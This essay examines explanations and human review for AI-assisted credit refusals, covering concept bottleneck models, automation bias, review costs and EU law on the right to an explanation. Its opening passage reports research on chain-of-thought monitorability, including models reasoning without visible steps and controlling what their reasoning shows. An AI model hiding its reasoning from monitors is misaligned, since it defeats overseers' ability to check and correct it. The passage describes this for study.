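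OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang, Low and colleagues, examines what makes a model's chain of thought easier or harder to monitor. The study measured how well models reason without writing out their steps and how well they can control what they write in the chain of thought. Models reasoned better without writing as the underlying model got better at predicting text, the main goal of the first and largest stage of training. Some changes to the network's design had the same effect. Later training by trial and error, and training on text written by other models, could increase control over the chain of thought. Wang and colleagues call both measures imperfect stand-ins for how easy a model is to monitor, but conclude that monitoring through the chain of thought will get harder as models become more intelligent.

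If that is right, the loss of visible reasoning is largely a side effect of making models better, and developers will not give up those improvements for readable explanations. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) asks all the leading companies to publish how the two are related in their own models, as OpenAI has done.

Training can also make a model's reasoning more revealing. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra training stage that rewards a model when its chain of thought reduces a reader's uncertainty about its answer. They tried it on three models whose reasoning had become less revealing through other training, and monitoring improved in all three. In models without that problem, the extra stage made unsafe answers easier to predict and the reasoning more relevant to the final answer. An applicant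 would need a more specific explanation, because a paragraph about her income and debts could make a refusal easy to predict and still omit the late payment.

### What a refused applicant could get today

The lender can provide the paragraph of reasons most easily. If it mentions a late payment, the applicant learns that her file contains one and can dispute it. She can do this even if the paragraph isn't faithful, since the entry is false whether or not it caused the refusal. If the paragraph mentions only her income and debts, she learns nothing about the late payment, and the hint experiments are good reason not to treat the omission as evidence that it played no part in the decision.

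The chain of thought might contain more, but the lender may not have it. *Beyond Training* (2026), which reviewed companies' documentation in May 2026, found that OpenAI gives customers summaries of its models' reasoning rather than the original text. Some Anthropic models leave the reasoning out of their responses by default. Summarizing adds another step at which a detail like the late payment could be lost.

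Activations are harder to access. A lender that rents a model over the internet cannot see them, so it would have to ask the model's developer. A lender that runs an open model could use the verbalisers that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released for several such models. These produce about 500 tokens of text per activation, so reading a 2,000-token application at a single layer would generate about a million tokens, including an unknown number of false details. An attribution graph would need an expert to interpret it, and the expert might well find nothing useful. Both methods are better suited to an auditor checking whether the lender's model responds to applicants' nationality than to a clerk answering one complaint.

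The lender could instead remove the late payment from the file and run the model again, which requires no access to the model's internals or reasoning. It should run both versions of the file several times, because the output can vary. If the model refused her in 19 of 20 runs with the entry and in 4 of 20 without it, she would have strong evidence that the entry mattered, whatever reasons the model gave. This is the "what-if" query that Freiesleben and colleagues recommend, and it works on a language model as it does on a scorecard. The lender needs the model version, instructions and documents it used on the day of the refusal, and it may not have kept them.

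## What human labelling, testing and review cost

A computer can rerun a loan application with a late payment removed in seconds. Somebody still has to identify the payment as a possible problem, check it and act on the result, and this labour costs far more than the computer time. Developers also need people earlier, to label the examples that some explainable models learn from and to test whether explanations help anyone.

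### Models that predict concepts first

A concept bottleneck model learns to turn raw input, such as an applicant's letter, into the few defined facts that a readable formula needs. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues built these models in two parts (*Concept Bottleneck Models*, 2020). The first part reads the raw input and estimates concepts that people have named in advance, such as whether a knee X-ray shows bone spurs. The second predicts the outcome from those estimates alone. A lender's version might read a letter and a credit file, estimate "stable job" and "recorded late payment", and calculate a score from the estimates.

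Developers can train the two parts together by minimising

Σᵢ [ L(f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ) + λ × Σⱼ L(gⱼ(xᵢ), cᵢⱼ) ]

Here xᵢ is the raw input for case i, g estimates the concepts, and f predicts the outcome from them. The true outcome is yᵢ, and cᵢⱼ is the label a person gave to concept j. L is a penalty that grows with the size of a mistake, and λ sets the weight of concept mistakes relative to outcome mistakes.

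Every training case therefore needs a label for every concept. Koh and colleagues used 36,369 knee X-rays. Radiologists had graded ten concepts on each one, so the model learned from over 360,000 expert judgements. A second test used 11,788 bird photographs with 112 yes-or-no attributes each, which required about 1.3 million labels. Because those labels were unreliable, the researchers replaced each one with the majority answer for the species.

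The bottleneck model was about as accurate as an ordinary network. In predicting the severity of arthritis from X-rays, on a scale from 0 to 3, its typical error was 0.418, against 0.441 for the ordinary network. It named the wrong bird species 19.9% of the time, against 17.5%.

For a disputed decision, the main advantage is that a person can correct a concept and see the outcome change. When Koh and colleagues replaced two of the ten estimated X-ray concepts with the radiologists' grades, the typical error fell from over 0.4 to about 0.3. Those grades came from the dataset, so the test shows what an expert could achieve by matching them, but not what a busy expert would achieve. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports a gain of 12 to 14 percentage points from adding one concept to each image in the 20 classes the model most often got wrong. But the researchers took that concept from the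 correct answer, which a real reviewer would not know.

Checking every concept takes time, so reviewers need to know which ones to check first. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) limits how many concepts a person may correct per case and chooses them by how strongly each affects the result. For the refused loan applicant, a program could put the late payment first on the reviewer's list, since removing it alone reverses the decision.

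The concept model itself would not notice the mistake. It would read her file and correctly report that the file contains a late payment.

A correction also works only if the model's concept means what its name suggests. In one X-ray model, Koh and colleagues set λ so low that the concepts diverged from the radiologists' grades, and entering the true grades then made predictions slightly worse. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, 2021) used post-hoc methods to examine which parts of an image the concepts responded to, and found nothing that matched the concepts' names. Post-hoc methods have their own weaknesses, but the criticism is serious. If "stable job" partly encodes an applicant's postcode, a reviewer who reads the concept is misled about the decision.

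### Letting other models do the labelling

Expert labels are slow to produce. According to *Better Generalizing to Unseen Concepts* (2026), a specialist took nearly six months to label the biomedical concepts in 300 research abstracts, while a set of language models labelled more than 90,000 abstracts for under $150. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) limited its machine labelling of images to 1,000 examples per concept because labelling the full dataset would have taken too much computing.

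The saving is certain, but the labels may be of poor quality. In *Concepts Worth Having*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026) compared models trained on human labels with three that relied on vision-language models, which connect images with text. They also built a hybrid, in which experts label a few hundred images and a statistical method extends those labels to similar ones. The scores below run from 0 to 1 and measure how well each model recognised the concepts. A score falls when a model misses a concept or detects one that isn't there.

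| Images | Human labels for all training images | Best of three machine-labelled models | Hybrid with 340 expert-labelled images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-drawn shapes | 0.99 | 0.57 | 0.91 |
| Celebrity faces | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| Skin lesions | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.67 |
| Birds | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

The machine-labelled models did worst on skin lesions, the only medical images in the test, where a wrong concept could do the most harm. On faces, one machine-labelled model scored 0.99 at its main task, predicting the person's recorded gender, but only 0.58 on concepts such as hair colour and make-up. A developer who checked only the predictions would have missed that the reasons the model displayed were often wrong.

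Another approach, from Li and Huai's *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), is to estimate how reliable each machine-made label is and allow for this in training.

The hybrid looks like better value for a lender. Suppose the lender has 5,000 past letters and ten concepts, and an employee who costs €40 an hour needs 15 seconds to label each concept in each letter. Labelling every letter would take 208 hours and cost about €8,300, while labelling 340 would take 14 hours and cost about €570. But Debole and colleagues tested images, so the lender would have to check that the method works on text, using a separate set of hand-labelled letters.

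### Whether explanations help people decide

Researchers can test an explanation on people in at least three ways. They can ask participants to predict what the model will do next, count how many of its mistakes participants catch, or ask how much they trust the model. Good results on one test don't guarantee good results on another. Someone contesting a refusal needs an explanation that helps people catch mistakes, but the *Anchors* user study tested only prediction.

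*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared people who saw only an AI system's prediction with people who also read an explanation written by a language model. The explanations made participants follow the AI more often, but their decisions were hardly more accurate. An exploratory analysis suggested this was because much of the extra reliance came in cases where the AI was wrong.

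Invented numbers make the pattern easier to see. Suppose a reviewer handles 100 yes-or-no cases, and the machine is right about 80 of them:

| | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions the reviewer follows (of 80) | 72 | 76 |
| Wrong predictions the reviewer follows (of 20) | 10 | 14 |
| Cases the reviewer decides correctly | 82 | 82 |
| Machine errors the reviewer catches | 10 | 6 |

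The lender would see no change in overall accuracy, and its reviewers would overrule the machine less often. But a wrongly refused applicant's chance of having a reviewer reverse the decision would have fallen from 50% to 30%.

Other results are more favourable. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) cites an experiment in which causal explanations helped people recognise that an AI system was unreliable, alongside others in which complicated explanations misled them. It adds that people working with an AI system often do better than people alone, but no better than the AI alone. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) separated the effects of predictions and explanations by revealing the prediction first, and found that the best form of support depends on the task. The user studies in DARPA's programme had found explanations more useful when the AI was wrong, the opposite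 of the 2026 result. A fluent paragraph from a language model may be more persuasive than the displays DARPA's teams tested, but no experiment here compares the two directly.

Because the effect can be positive or negative, a lender would have to test its own explanations on its own reviewers. It could plant known errors, such as a stranger's late payment, in copies of old files. If 20 reviewers judged 30 files each at 12 minutes per file, the test would take 120 hours and cost €4,800 at €40 an hour. If each reviewer's files contained ten planted errors and half the reviewers saw the new explanation, each group would have 100 chances to catch an error. That would be enough to detect a rise in the catch rate from 50% to 80%, but not to reliably detect a rise to 55%, because chance could easily produce a gap that small.

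### The AI Act's duty of human oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems, which include those for assessing credit, so that people can oversee them effectively. As *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) summarises it, overseers must be able to do five things:

- understand what the system can and cannot do
- stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
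- interpret the output correctly
- disregard or override it
- stop the system

Article 26 covers the organisation that uses the system. The lender, as deployer, must assign oversight to competent, trained staff with enough authority.

These duties require much less than a human decision in every case. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* stresses that a person must be able to override the system, but need not be present. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes people who approve each decision, people who monitor the system and step in for exceptions, and people who set its objectives and review its overall performance. A lender might choose any of these, but only the first guarantees that somebody looks at the refused applicant's file. Meaningful human involvement can also take a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR, which gives lenders another reason to employ reviewers.

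*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns Article 14 into three practical questions for employers: whether more than one person oversees each case, whether they can correct errors the system made in reading a document rather than only accept or reject its result, and whether anyone uses their disagreements to improve the system. An employer could answer no to all three and still have someone with "oversight" in their job title.

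### Reviewers who defer to the machine

The law requires reviewers to be alert to automation bias, but awareness may not protect them. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* describes a randomised study by Wang and colleagues in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. This is a share of the errors, not of all diagnoses, so it doesn't show that the clinicians would have done better without the AI. It does suggest that a large share of errors under human oversight occur because people accept the machine's mistakes.

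The problem is older than modern AI. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recounts a 1999 study by Skitka and colleagues, in which flight crews followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves and cross-checked less when the automation was present. In a 2020 experiment, dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI system's wrong answer. Professional training is therefore not a sufficient safeguard, although *AI Knows Best?* cites evidence that non-experts are more susceptible.

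According to *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026), deference is most dangerous when people are short of time, the task is demanding and the system seems authoritative. A clerk working through refusals at a fixed rate per hour is at least short of time. The lender could ask her to record her own view before she sees the system's decision. It could instead have a second person review each file independently, which would double the wages.

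Neither measure would necessarily help the loan applicant. A clerk who judges the application entirely for herself will still see a modest income, three debts and a late payment, and may well refuse the loan. To catch the error, she has to doubt the file as well as the machine, and contact whoever reported the late payment.

### A review budget

Suppose a lender refuses 20,000 people a year, and 600 of the refusals are wrong. A review takes 12 minutes, and a reviewer costs €40 an hour. The cost of each corrected mistake is

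(number of reviews × hours per review × hourly cost) ÷ (wrong refusals among them × catch rate)

The catch rate is the share of wrong refusals that reviewers notice and reverse. Reviewing all 20,000 takes 4,000 hours and costs €160,000. If reviewers catch half the mistakes, they correct 300, at about €533 each.

The lender could instead review only the refusals that people appeal against. Suppose 1,000 people appeal, and 150 of them were wrongly refused. The reviews cost €8,000, and reviewers who catch half of the mistakes correct 75, at about €107 each. Each correction costs a fifth as much because 15% of the appeals involve a wrong refusal, compared with 3% of all refusals. But another 450 wrongly refused people never appeal, so nobody reviews their cases.

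| Catch rate | Review everyone: corrections | Cost per correction | Review appeals only: corrections | Cost per correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 120 | €1,333 | 30 | €267 |
| 50% | 300 | €533 | 75 | €107 |
| 80% | 480 | €333 | 120 | €67 |

An explanation that raised the catch rate from 50% to 80% would lead to 180 more corrections under full review, for the same wages. If the lender is willing to pay €533 per correction, those are worth €96,000 a year, or €4.80 per refusal. Even if the explanation slowed reviewers down, each review could take 19 minutes instead of 12 before a correction cost more than €533. A persuasive explanation that lowered the catch rate to 20% would leave 180 more people wrongly refused, and the lender would still pay €160,000.

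The explanation sent to applicants also affects who appeals. The woman in the loan example has no reason to appeal until she learns that her file contains a late payment. Suppose that sending applicants a list of the recorded facts doubled the number of appeals to 2,000 and the number of justified ones to 300. At the same 50% catch rate, reviewers would correct twice as many mistakes, 150 in total, for €16,000, which is still €107 each. If the lists mainly prompted unjustified appeals, each correction would cost more.

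Full review looks worse once an appeals system exists. Reviewing the 19,000 refusals without an appeal would cost €152,000 and produce 225 more corrections, at about €676 each. Reviewers also wrongly reverse some correct refusals. If they reversed 1% of the 19,400 correct refusals, the lender would make 194 loans it should have refused, and some of those borrowers would default. The budget leaves out these losses and the cost of training reviewers and checking records with outside organisations.

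### What governments expect it to cost

The European Commission's *Impact assessment / Proposal for a Regulation laying down requirements for Artificial Intelligence* estimated that meeting the AI Act's substantive requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 once, plus a recurring €5,000 to €8,000, for each AI application. Verifying compliance would add €3,000 to €7,500. If the lender spent the entire recurring amount on review at €40 an hour, it could pay for 625 to 1,000 reviews of 12 minutes each, which could cover the appeals in the example but not the 20,000 refusals.

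The Commission's supporting study, *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021), gives much larger figures. It estimated that a company would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set up a quality management system and get one product through assessment, plus €71,400 a year afterwards. CEPS (2021), the research institute that led the study, has pointed out that only providers without such a system would bear the full cost. Most of the annual sum pays one employee to maintain the system and its documents, not to review decisions. Reviewing 20,000 refusals would take about two more full-time employees. Haataja and Bryson (2021), in *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?*, warn against mixing the study's figures with the Commission's, because the Commission left out some categories of cost.

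Behnke, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment*, estimated that California's proposed rules on automated decisions would cost each business $21,874 to $32,810 in the first year. They assumed that a software developer would spend four to six hours on the work on each of 60 working days. Their central estimate of the first-year cost for all businesses was $835 million. CalChamber Alert's *Proposed Privacy Regulations Will Hurt Business, Consumers* (2024) reported criticism that the state had understated the cost of its wider package of privacy rules, partly by underestimating auditors' and employees' pay.

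California then narrowed the rules to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in significant decisions. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons* estimates that they will apply to 5,233 firms and cost $447.7 million over ten years, or about $8,600 per firm per year. Under the final rules, a business doesn't have to let people opt out of such a decision if they can appeal to a human reviewer. The reviewer must know how to interpret the system's output, consider what the person submits and have the authority to change the decision. Behnke and colleagues had modelled compliance as a single amount of developer time and had not priced appeals separately.

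Both governments therefore say much more about the cost of setting up a compliant system than about the cost of using it to reconsider cases. Set-up costs are about the same for a lender with 500 refusals a year as for one with 500,000, but review costs rise with each case.

The provider pays to design a system that people can oversee, and will presumably recover this through its prices. The deployer pays the reviewers. Small firms spread the fixed costs over fewer decisions, and lenders may pass some of their costs on to borrowers. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement* lists the cost to individuals as unknown. People who appeal also spend time collecting documents. If a lender wrongly refuses applicants and never reviews the decision, they go without the loan or borrow elsewhere on worse terms.

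### Whether the law should require review

Lenders have too little reason to pay for review voluntarily. When a lender wrongly refuses a loan, it loses the profit on that loan, but the applicant can lose a home. If the profit is €300, a lender concerned only with money will not spend €533 to correct the mistake, even if the applicant loses thousands. A legal duty can make the lender take the applicant's loss into account. A reviewer can also consider facts outside the model, such as proof that the late payment belongs to someone else. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) adds that human oversight can support dignity, legitimacy and accountability, which the cost per correction does not measure.

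According to the same analysis, people trust an AI system more when they hear that a human is involved, but humans have performed poorly at overseeing algorithms. A lender could therefore gain trust by employing reviewers who approve nearly everything the machine suggests. The same money might correct more mistakes if spent on better records or a more accurate model. For example, a program that compared names and addresses across credit files might find the stranger's late payment more cheaply than any reviewer could.

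These objections are strong against compulsory review of every refusal, at least for small loans, but much weaker against a right to appeal. An appeal costs far less per correction and involves the one person who knows that the payment isn't hers. Even €676 per additional correction seems cheap when a decision can leave someone without housing or income.

A right to appeal still needs conditions, or reviewers could satisfy it by glancing at the screen. In Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment filed in October 2026 on draft rules in Colorado, Kerry Thornhill proposes requiring reasons specific to the decision, reviewers who can change the outcome, and records, made during the review, of what the reviewers considered. She contrasts telling a job applicant that an employer considered "employment information" with telling him that it recorded four months of relevant experience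 and required twelve. The applicant can check the second statement against his own history.

Appeals will still miss people who don't know anything is wrong. A lender could look for them by reviewing 1,000 randomly chosen refusals that weren't appealed, for another €8,000. If reviewers caught 50% of the mistakes, the lender would correct only about 12 directly. But if several of those came from a credit bureau attaching late payments to the wrong files, the lender could have the bureau correct its records and then rerun every affected application.

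## The right to an explanation in European law

People can make little use of an appeals system if they don't know why a decision went against them. Three European Union laws give someone who is refused a loan some right to find out: the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018; the Consumer Credit Directive of 2023; and the AI Act of 2024. They differ in who must answer the applicant, how large a part a machine must have played in the decision, and what the applicant can ask for.

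| Provision | Who must answer | When it applies | What she can obtain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1), general right of access | The controller, which is the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data | An organisation holds or uses data about her | The data, with a copy |
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The controller that takes the decision | A solely automated decision has legal or similarly significant effects on her | Meaningful information about the logic, and about the significance and expected consequences |
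| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | The lender | A credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data | An explanation of the assessment, a chance to respond and a review |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The deployer | The deployer bases a decision with legal or similarly significant effects on the output of a listed high-risk AI system | An explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision |

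### The dispute over the GDPR's wording

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. A controller that relies on a contract or on consent must at least allow the person to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must also contain suitable safeguards.

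The GDPR mentions a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" in recital 71, among the safeguards for automated decisions, but not in Article 22. Recitals are numbered paragraphs of the preamble that help courts interpret the articles but create no rights on their own. Article 15(1)(h) is binding but vaguer. It entitles a person to know whether automated decision-making is used and to receive "meaningful information about the logic involved".

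Academics disagreed for years about whether the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation. Goodman and Flaxman started the debate in 2016 when they argued, in *European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision-Making and a "Right to Explanation"*, that the GDPR would effectively let people ask for an explanation of an algorithm's decision about them.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi replied in 2017 with *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*. They distinguished between explaining how a system works in general, which a controller can do before it makes any decision, and giving the reasons for a particular decision, which it can do only afterwards. Only the recital included a right to those reasons. The European Parliament had wanted that right in the article itself, but the final version of the article omitted it. The phrase "meaningful information about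 the logic involved" also appears in Articles 13 and 14, which list what controllers must disclose around the time they obtain a person's data, usually before any decision exists. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi concluded that the phrase could hardly mean something different in Article 15. On their reading, the loan applicant could learn that the lender considers income, debts and payment history, but not that it rejected her because of a late payment.

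Selbst and Powles disagreed in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*, also from 2017. They argued that information is meaningful only if the person who receives it can use it, at a minimum to exercise her other rights under the GDPR. One of those is the right to contest the decision, which she can't do sensibly without knowing the reasons for it. They concluded that the binding text contained a right to explanation, regardless of what the recital added.

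The dispute was limited to solely automated decisions, because Article 15(1)(h) refers to Article 22. Even if Selbst and Powles were right, an organisation could avoid the duty to explain by arguing that it had not taken such a decision.

### When a credit score counts as a decision

Credit bureaus had a good argument that they only supplied information and that their customers made the decisions. SCHUFA, a private German company that calculates scores predicting whether people will pay their debts and sells them to banks and other businesses, made this argument to a woman known in the proceedings as OQ. A lender had refused her a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and asked it to erase entries that she said were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but it cited trade secrecy and refused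 to disclose which facts it had used and how it had weighted them.

The data protection authority in Hesse rejected OQ's complaint, and she went to court. The case reached the Court of Justice of the European Union, which ruled against SCHUFA's position in *Case C-634/21* (2023). Article 22 applies to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. The Court read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score. The German court had found that a bank almost always refuses a loan when the score is too low, so the score itself affected her significantly. A credit bureau therefore takes an automated decision whenever a customer such as a bank "draws strongly" on its score in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract.

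The Court of Justice was trying to close a gap in legal protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could not have demanded an explanation from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would not have made the decision. She could have asked the bank, but a bank generally doesn't know how the credit bureau calculated the score.

The judgment also describes Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person affected never invokes it. A bureau whose scores count as decisions may therefore calculate them only if one of the three exceptions applies. The German judges seriously doubted that a German law on scoring provided an exception, but the Court left that for them to decide.

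The ruling depends heavily on how lenders use the score. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, notes that it was not obvious a score could be a decision, and that the Court relied on the German court's description of what banks do with it. A credit bureau could still argue that Article 22 did not apply to it if lenders weighed its score against their own information and regularly lent to people with low scores.

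In the loan example, the lender calculates the score itself and an officer confirms the refusal, so whether Article 22 applies depends on what the officer did. Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025) explain in *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, a legal opinion on the AI Act, that a decision is still automated if the person involved lacks the training or authority to depart from the machine's proposal. But many lawyers thought that Article 22 ceased to apply once someone had been able to examine the individual case, even if that person tended to agree with the machine. On that view, the lender would owe no explanation under Article 15(1)(h), although reviewers who defer to the machine are a well-documented problem.

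### What the explanation has to contain

In February 2025, the Court settled the older dispute in a case about a €10-a-month phone contract. A mobile operator had refused the contract to an Austrian customer, known as CK, based on an automated assessment by the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet Austria that she could not afford it. The data protection authority ordered the bureau to explain the logic behind the assessment, and the bureau appealed, citing trade secrecy.

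The bureau had told CK little. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the bureau said that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The score it sent her indicated very good credit, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal. An Austrian court decided in 2019 that the bureau had broken the law. The decision became final, but the bureau disclosed nothing more. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the decision, considered the existing information sufficient, so CK sued again.

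The Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what a proper answer would include. The expert listed CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value the bureau had assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. To let CK check this information, the bureau would also have to supply the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice how much of this the GDPR required.

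The Court of Justice held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of the mechanism behind an automated decision and of its result. Much as Selbst and Powles had done, it took the purpose of the right from Article 22, reasoning that people cannot effectively contest a decision if they cannot understand the reasons for it. It cited recital 71 in support but based the right on Article 15(1)(h), which is binding. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi were correct that the recital alone could not create a right, but the Court rejected their narrow reading of Article 15.

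The controller must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" in using the person's data to reach the result. The word "actually" means the explanation must be faithful, in the sense used for explanation methods, so a plausible account of how such scores usually work would not be enough. In CK's case, if the bureau had used one calculation for the phone company and described another to her, it would have to explain how it obtained the real result and why the two differed.

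The explanation must also be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets the duty. The Court did not say that a controller may always keep the formula secret. Complexity does not excuse a controller from giving an explanation. Under the judgment, the person must be able to understand which of her data the controller used. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), which has no legal force, adds that she must understand how the controller used them.

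The judgment's one concrete suggestion is that, for profiling like the bureau's, the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is close to the counterfactual explanation that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell had proposed. But the Court did not require counterfactuals, and it did not say which changes a controller has to report when several would reverse the decision.

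The Vienna court had also asked whether CK must be able to check that the explanation was true. The Court of Justice did not adopt the expert's list, and its answer does not include a right for her to verify the explanation herself. The court noted that she could check her own data through the general right of access in the opening words of Article 15(1). Someone who suspects that the explanation is false, even though the data are right, will probably need a regulator or a judge to check it.

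For the loan applicant, the general right of access may be more useful than the right to an explanation. It covers her personal data no matter who or what made the decision, so she can use it even if the officer's review was meaningful. The lender normally has a month to answer and cannot charge for a first copy. She can ask for any available information about where the data came from, and Article 16 lets her have false data corrected. Her request would show her the late payment and perhaps the company that reported it. However, she has to think to make the request, and correcting the file doesn't oblige the lender to reconsider the loan. For that she needs a right to contest the decision or have it reviewed.

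### Trade secrets

Austrian law used to deny access, as a rule, whenever access would reveal a business or trade secret. The Court of Justice held that a country cannot decide the outcome in advance. Protecting trade secrets is a legitimate interest, as is protecting the privacy of other people whose scores a controller might have to reveal, but neither justifies withholding all information.

A controller that considers some of the required information protected must give it to the competent data protection authority or court, which weighs the interests in the individual case and decides how much of it the person may see. Rijo (2026) reports in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* that Germany's top civil court has since rejected a blanket trade-secret defence by SCHUFA.

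This arrangement is sensible because the authority can check a formula without publishing it. But the borrower may get an answer only after starting a formal dispute, and that answer may leave out the weights she wanted to see.

### The lender's duty under the Consumer Credit Directive

Article 18(8) of Directive 2023/2225, which has applied since 20 November 2026, covers any creditworthiness assessment that "involves" automated processing of personal data, so the right no longer depends on whether a human took part. The loan applicant would qualify even if the officer had studied her file for an hour.

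Her right to demand human intervention from the lender has three parts. First, the lender must give her a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its significance and effects on the decision. A recital adds that this explanation should cover the main variables. Second, she can express her point of view. Third, she can ask the lender to review both the assessment and the decision on the loan. The GDPR's right to correct data does not include such a review.

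The directive also requires lenders to give rejected applicants some information even if they don't ask for it. A lender must tell the applicant about the rejection without delay and, if it used automated processing, inform her of her right to a human assessment and how to contest the decision. Under Article 19, if the rejection is based on a check of a credit database, the lender must tell her the result of the check, which database it was and what categories of data it took into account. The loan applicant could therefore learn about the late payment from the refusal letter, if the lender describes the result in enough detail.

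The directive's right to an explanation covers most consumer loans up to €100,000, but not mortgages, job applications or benefit claims. It takes effect through national laws, so a borrower relies on her own country's version. The lender has the duty to explain, but one that buys a finished score will have to get the reasons from the credit bureau, and may know no more about them than the banks in the SCHUFA case did. The borrower might then need to use the directive against the lender and the GDPR against the bureau.

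### Article 86 of the AI Act

The AI Act mostly regulates AI systems as products. Wendehorst and Dorffner call Article 86 the Act's only individual right in the narrow sense. The European Parliament added this right late in the negotiations, and the Commission's proposal had nothing like it.

*Article 86* of the AI Act, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, lets a person ask the deployer of an AI system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. This applies when the deployer based its decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, in a way that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. Because the test is her own view of the harm, she doesn't have to prove a violation before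 asking.

Annex III includes systems for selecting job applicants, deciding on promotion and dismissal, admitting students, granting public benefits, assessing credit, and pricing life and health insurance. The credit category excludes systems that detect financial fraud.

Article 86 was meant to cover more decisions than Article 22 of the GDPR, because people often make the final decision after seeing a machine's output. Its exact scope is unclear because the article refers to decisions taken "on the basis of" the output, while recital 171 refers to decisions based mainly on it. Wendehorst and Dorffner concede that the SCHUFA judgment removed much of the need for a separate right. They argue that the legislature must still have intended to add something, and that Article 86 should cover any use of an output that is by its nature capable of materially influencing the decision.

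Some decisions fall outside it:

- Article 86 excludes safety systems for critical infrastructure, although they are in Annex III.
- EU law, or national law that complies with it, can restrict the right.
- A provider can classify a system as not high-risk, despite its field of use, if it doesn't materially influence decisions. Wendehorst and Dorffner accept that Article 86 then does not apply. But they argue that a deployer of a high-risk system cannot escape by saying that it used the system only in a minor way.
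- Article 86 applies only "to the extent that" other EU law does not already provide the right.

The last of these matters most to borrowers. If a lender refuses a loan by automated means alone, the GDPR already gives the borrower a right to an explanation, and if a human takes part in refusing a consumer loan, the directive does. Article 86 may still add something in these cases, because it covers the main elements of the whole decision, including any unrelated to the automated assessment. But it is more useful to people such as a job applicant whom a recruiter rejects after reading an AI system's ranking, because the recruiter's involvement may take the decision outside Article 22 and consumer credit rules don't apply.

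It is less clear what the deployer has to write. Hospes, Müller and colleagues (2025) note in *Enlightenment 4.0*, a report for the Austrian government, that the article gives companies no detailed instructions. The article also sets no deadline for the answer.

### Whether anyone can use Article 86 yet

Under Article 113 of the AI Act, the general date of application is 2 August 2026, but some parts have other dates. In July 2026, the EU changed some of the other dates because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postpones Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3 until 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III. These sections contain the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, the requirements for such systems, and the duties of providers and deployers. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which the amendment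 did not postpone.

On one reading, the right has therefore existed since 2 August 2026. When the legislature amended the list of dates, it named the parts it wanted to delay, and Article 86 was not among them. Stanciu (2025), in *Zwischen Innovation und Verantwortung*, gave that date before the amendment. A law firm's note, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), treats everything the amendment did not delay as applicable from then, though its discussion of the date does not mention Article 86 specifically. Annex III also describes the listed uses in ordinary language, so a reader can tell that a credit model is among them without the rest of Chapter III.

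On the other reading, the right exists but does not yet apply to any system. Article 86 covers only a "high-risk AI system", and a use listed in Annex III makes a system high-risk only through Article 6, which is in the postponed part of Chapter III. Article 6 also exempts systems that don't materially influence decisions, so without it a deployer could not tell whether its system was covered. Wendehorst and Dorffner wrote before the amendment and did not discuss this problem, but their view that the system must actually be high-risk under Article 6 supports the later date.

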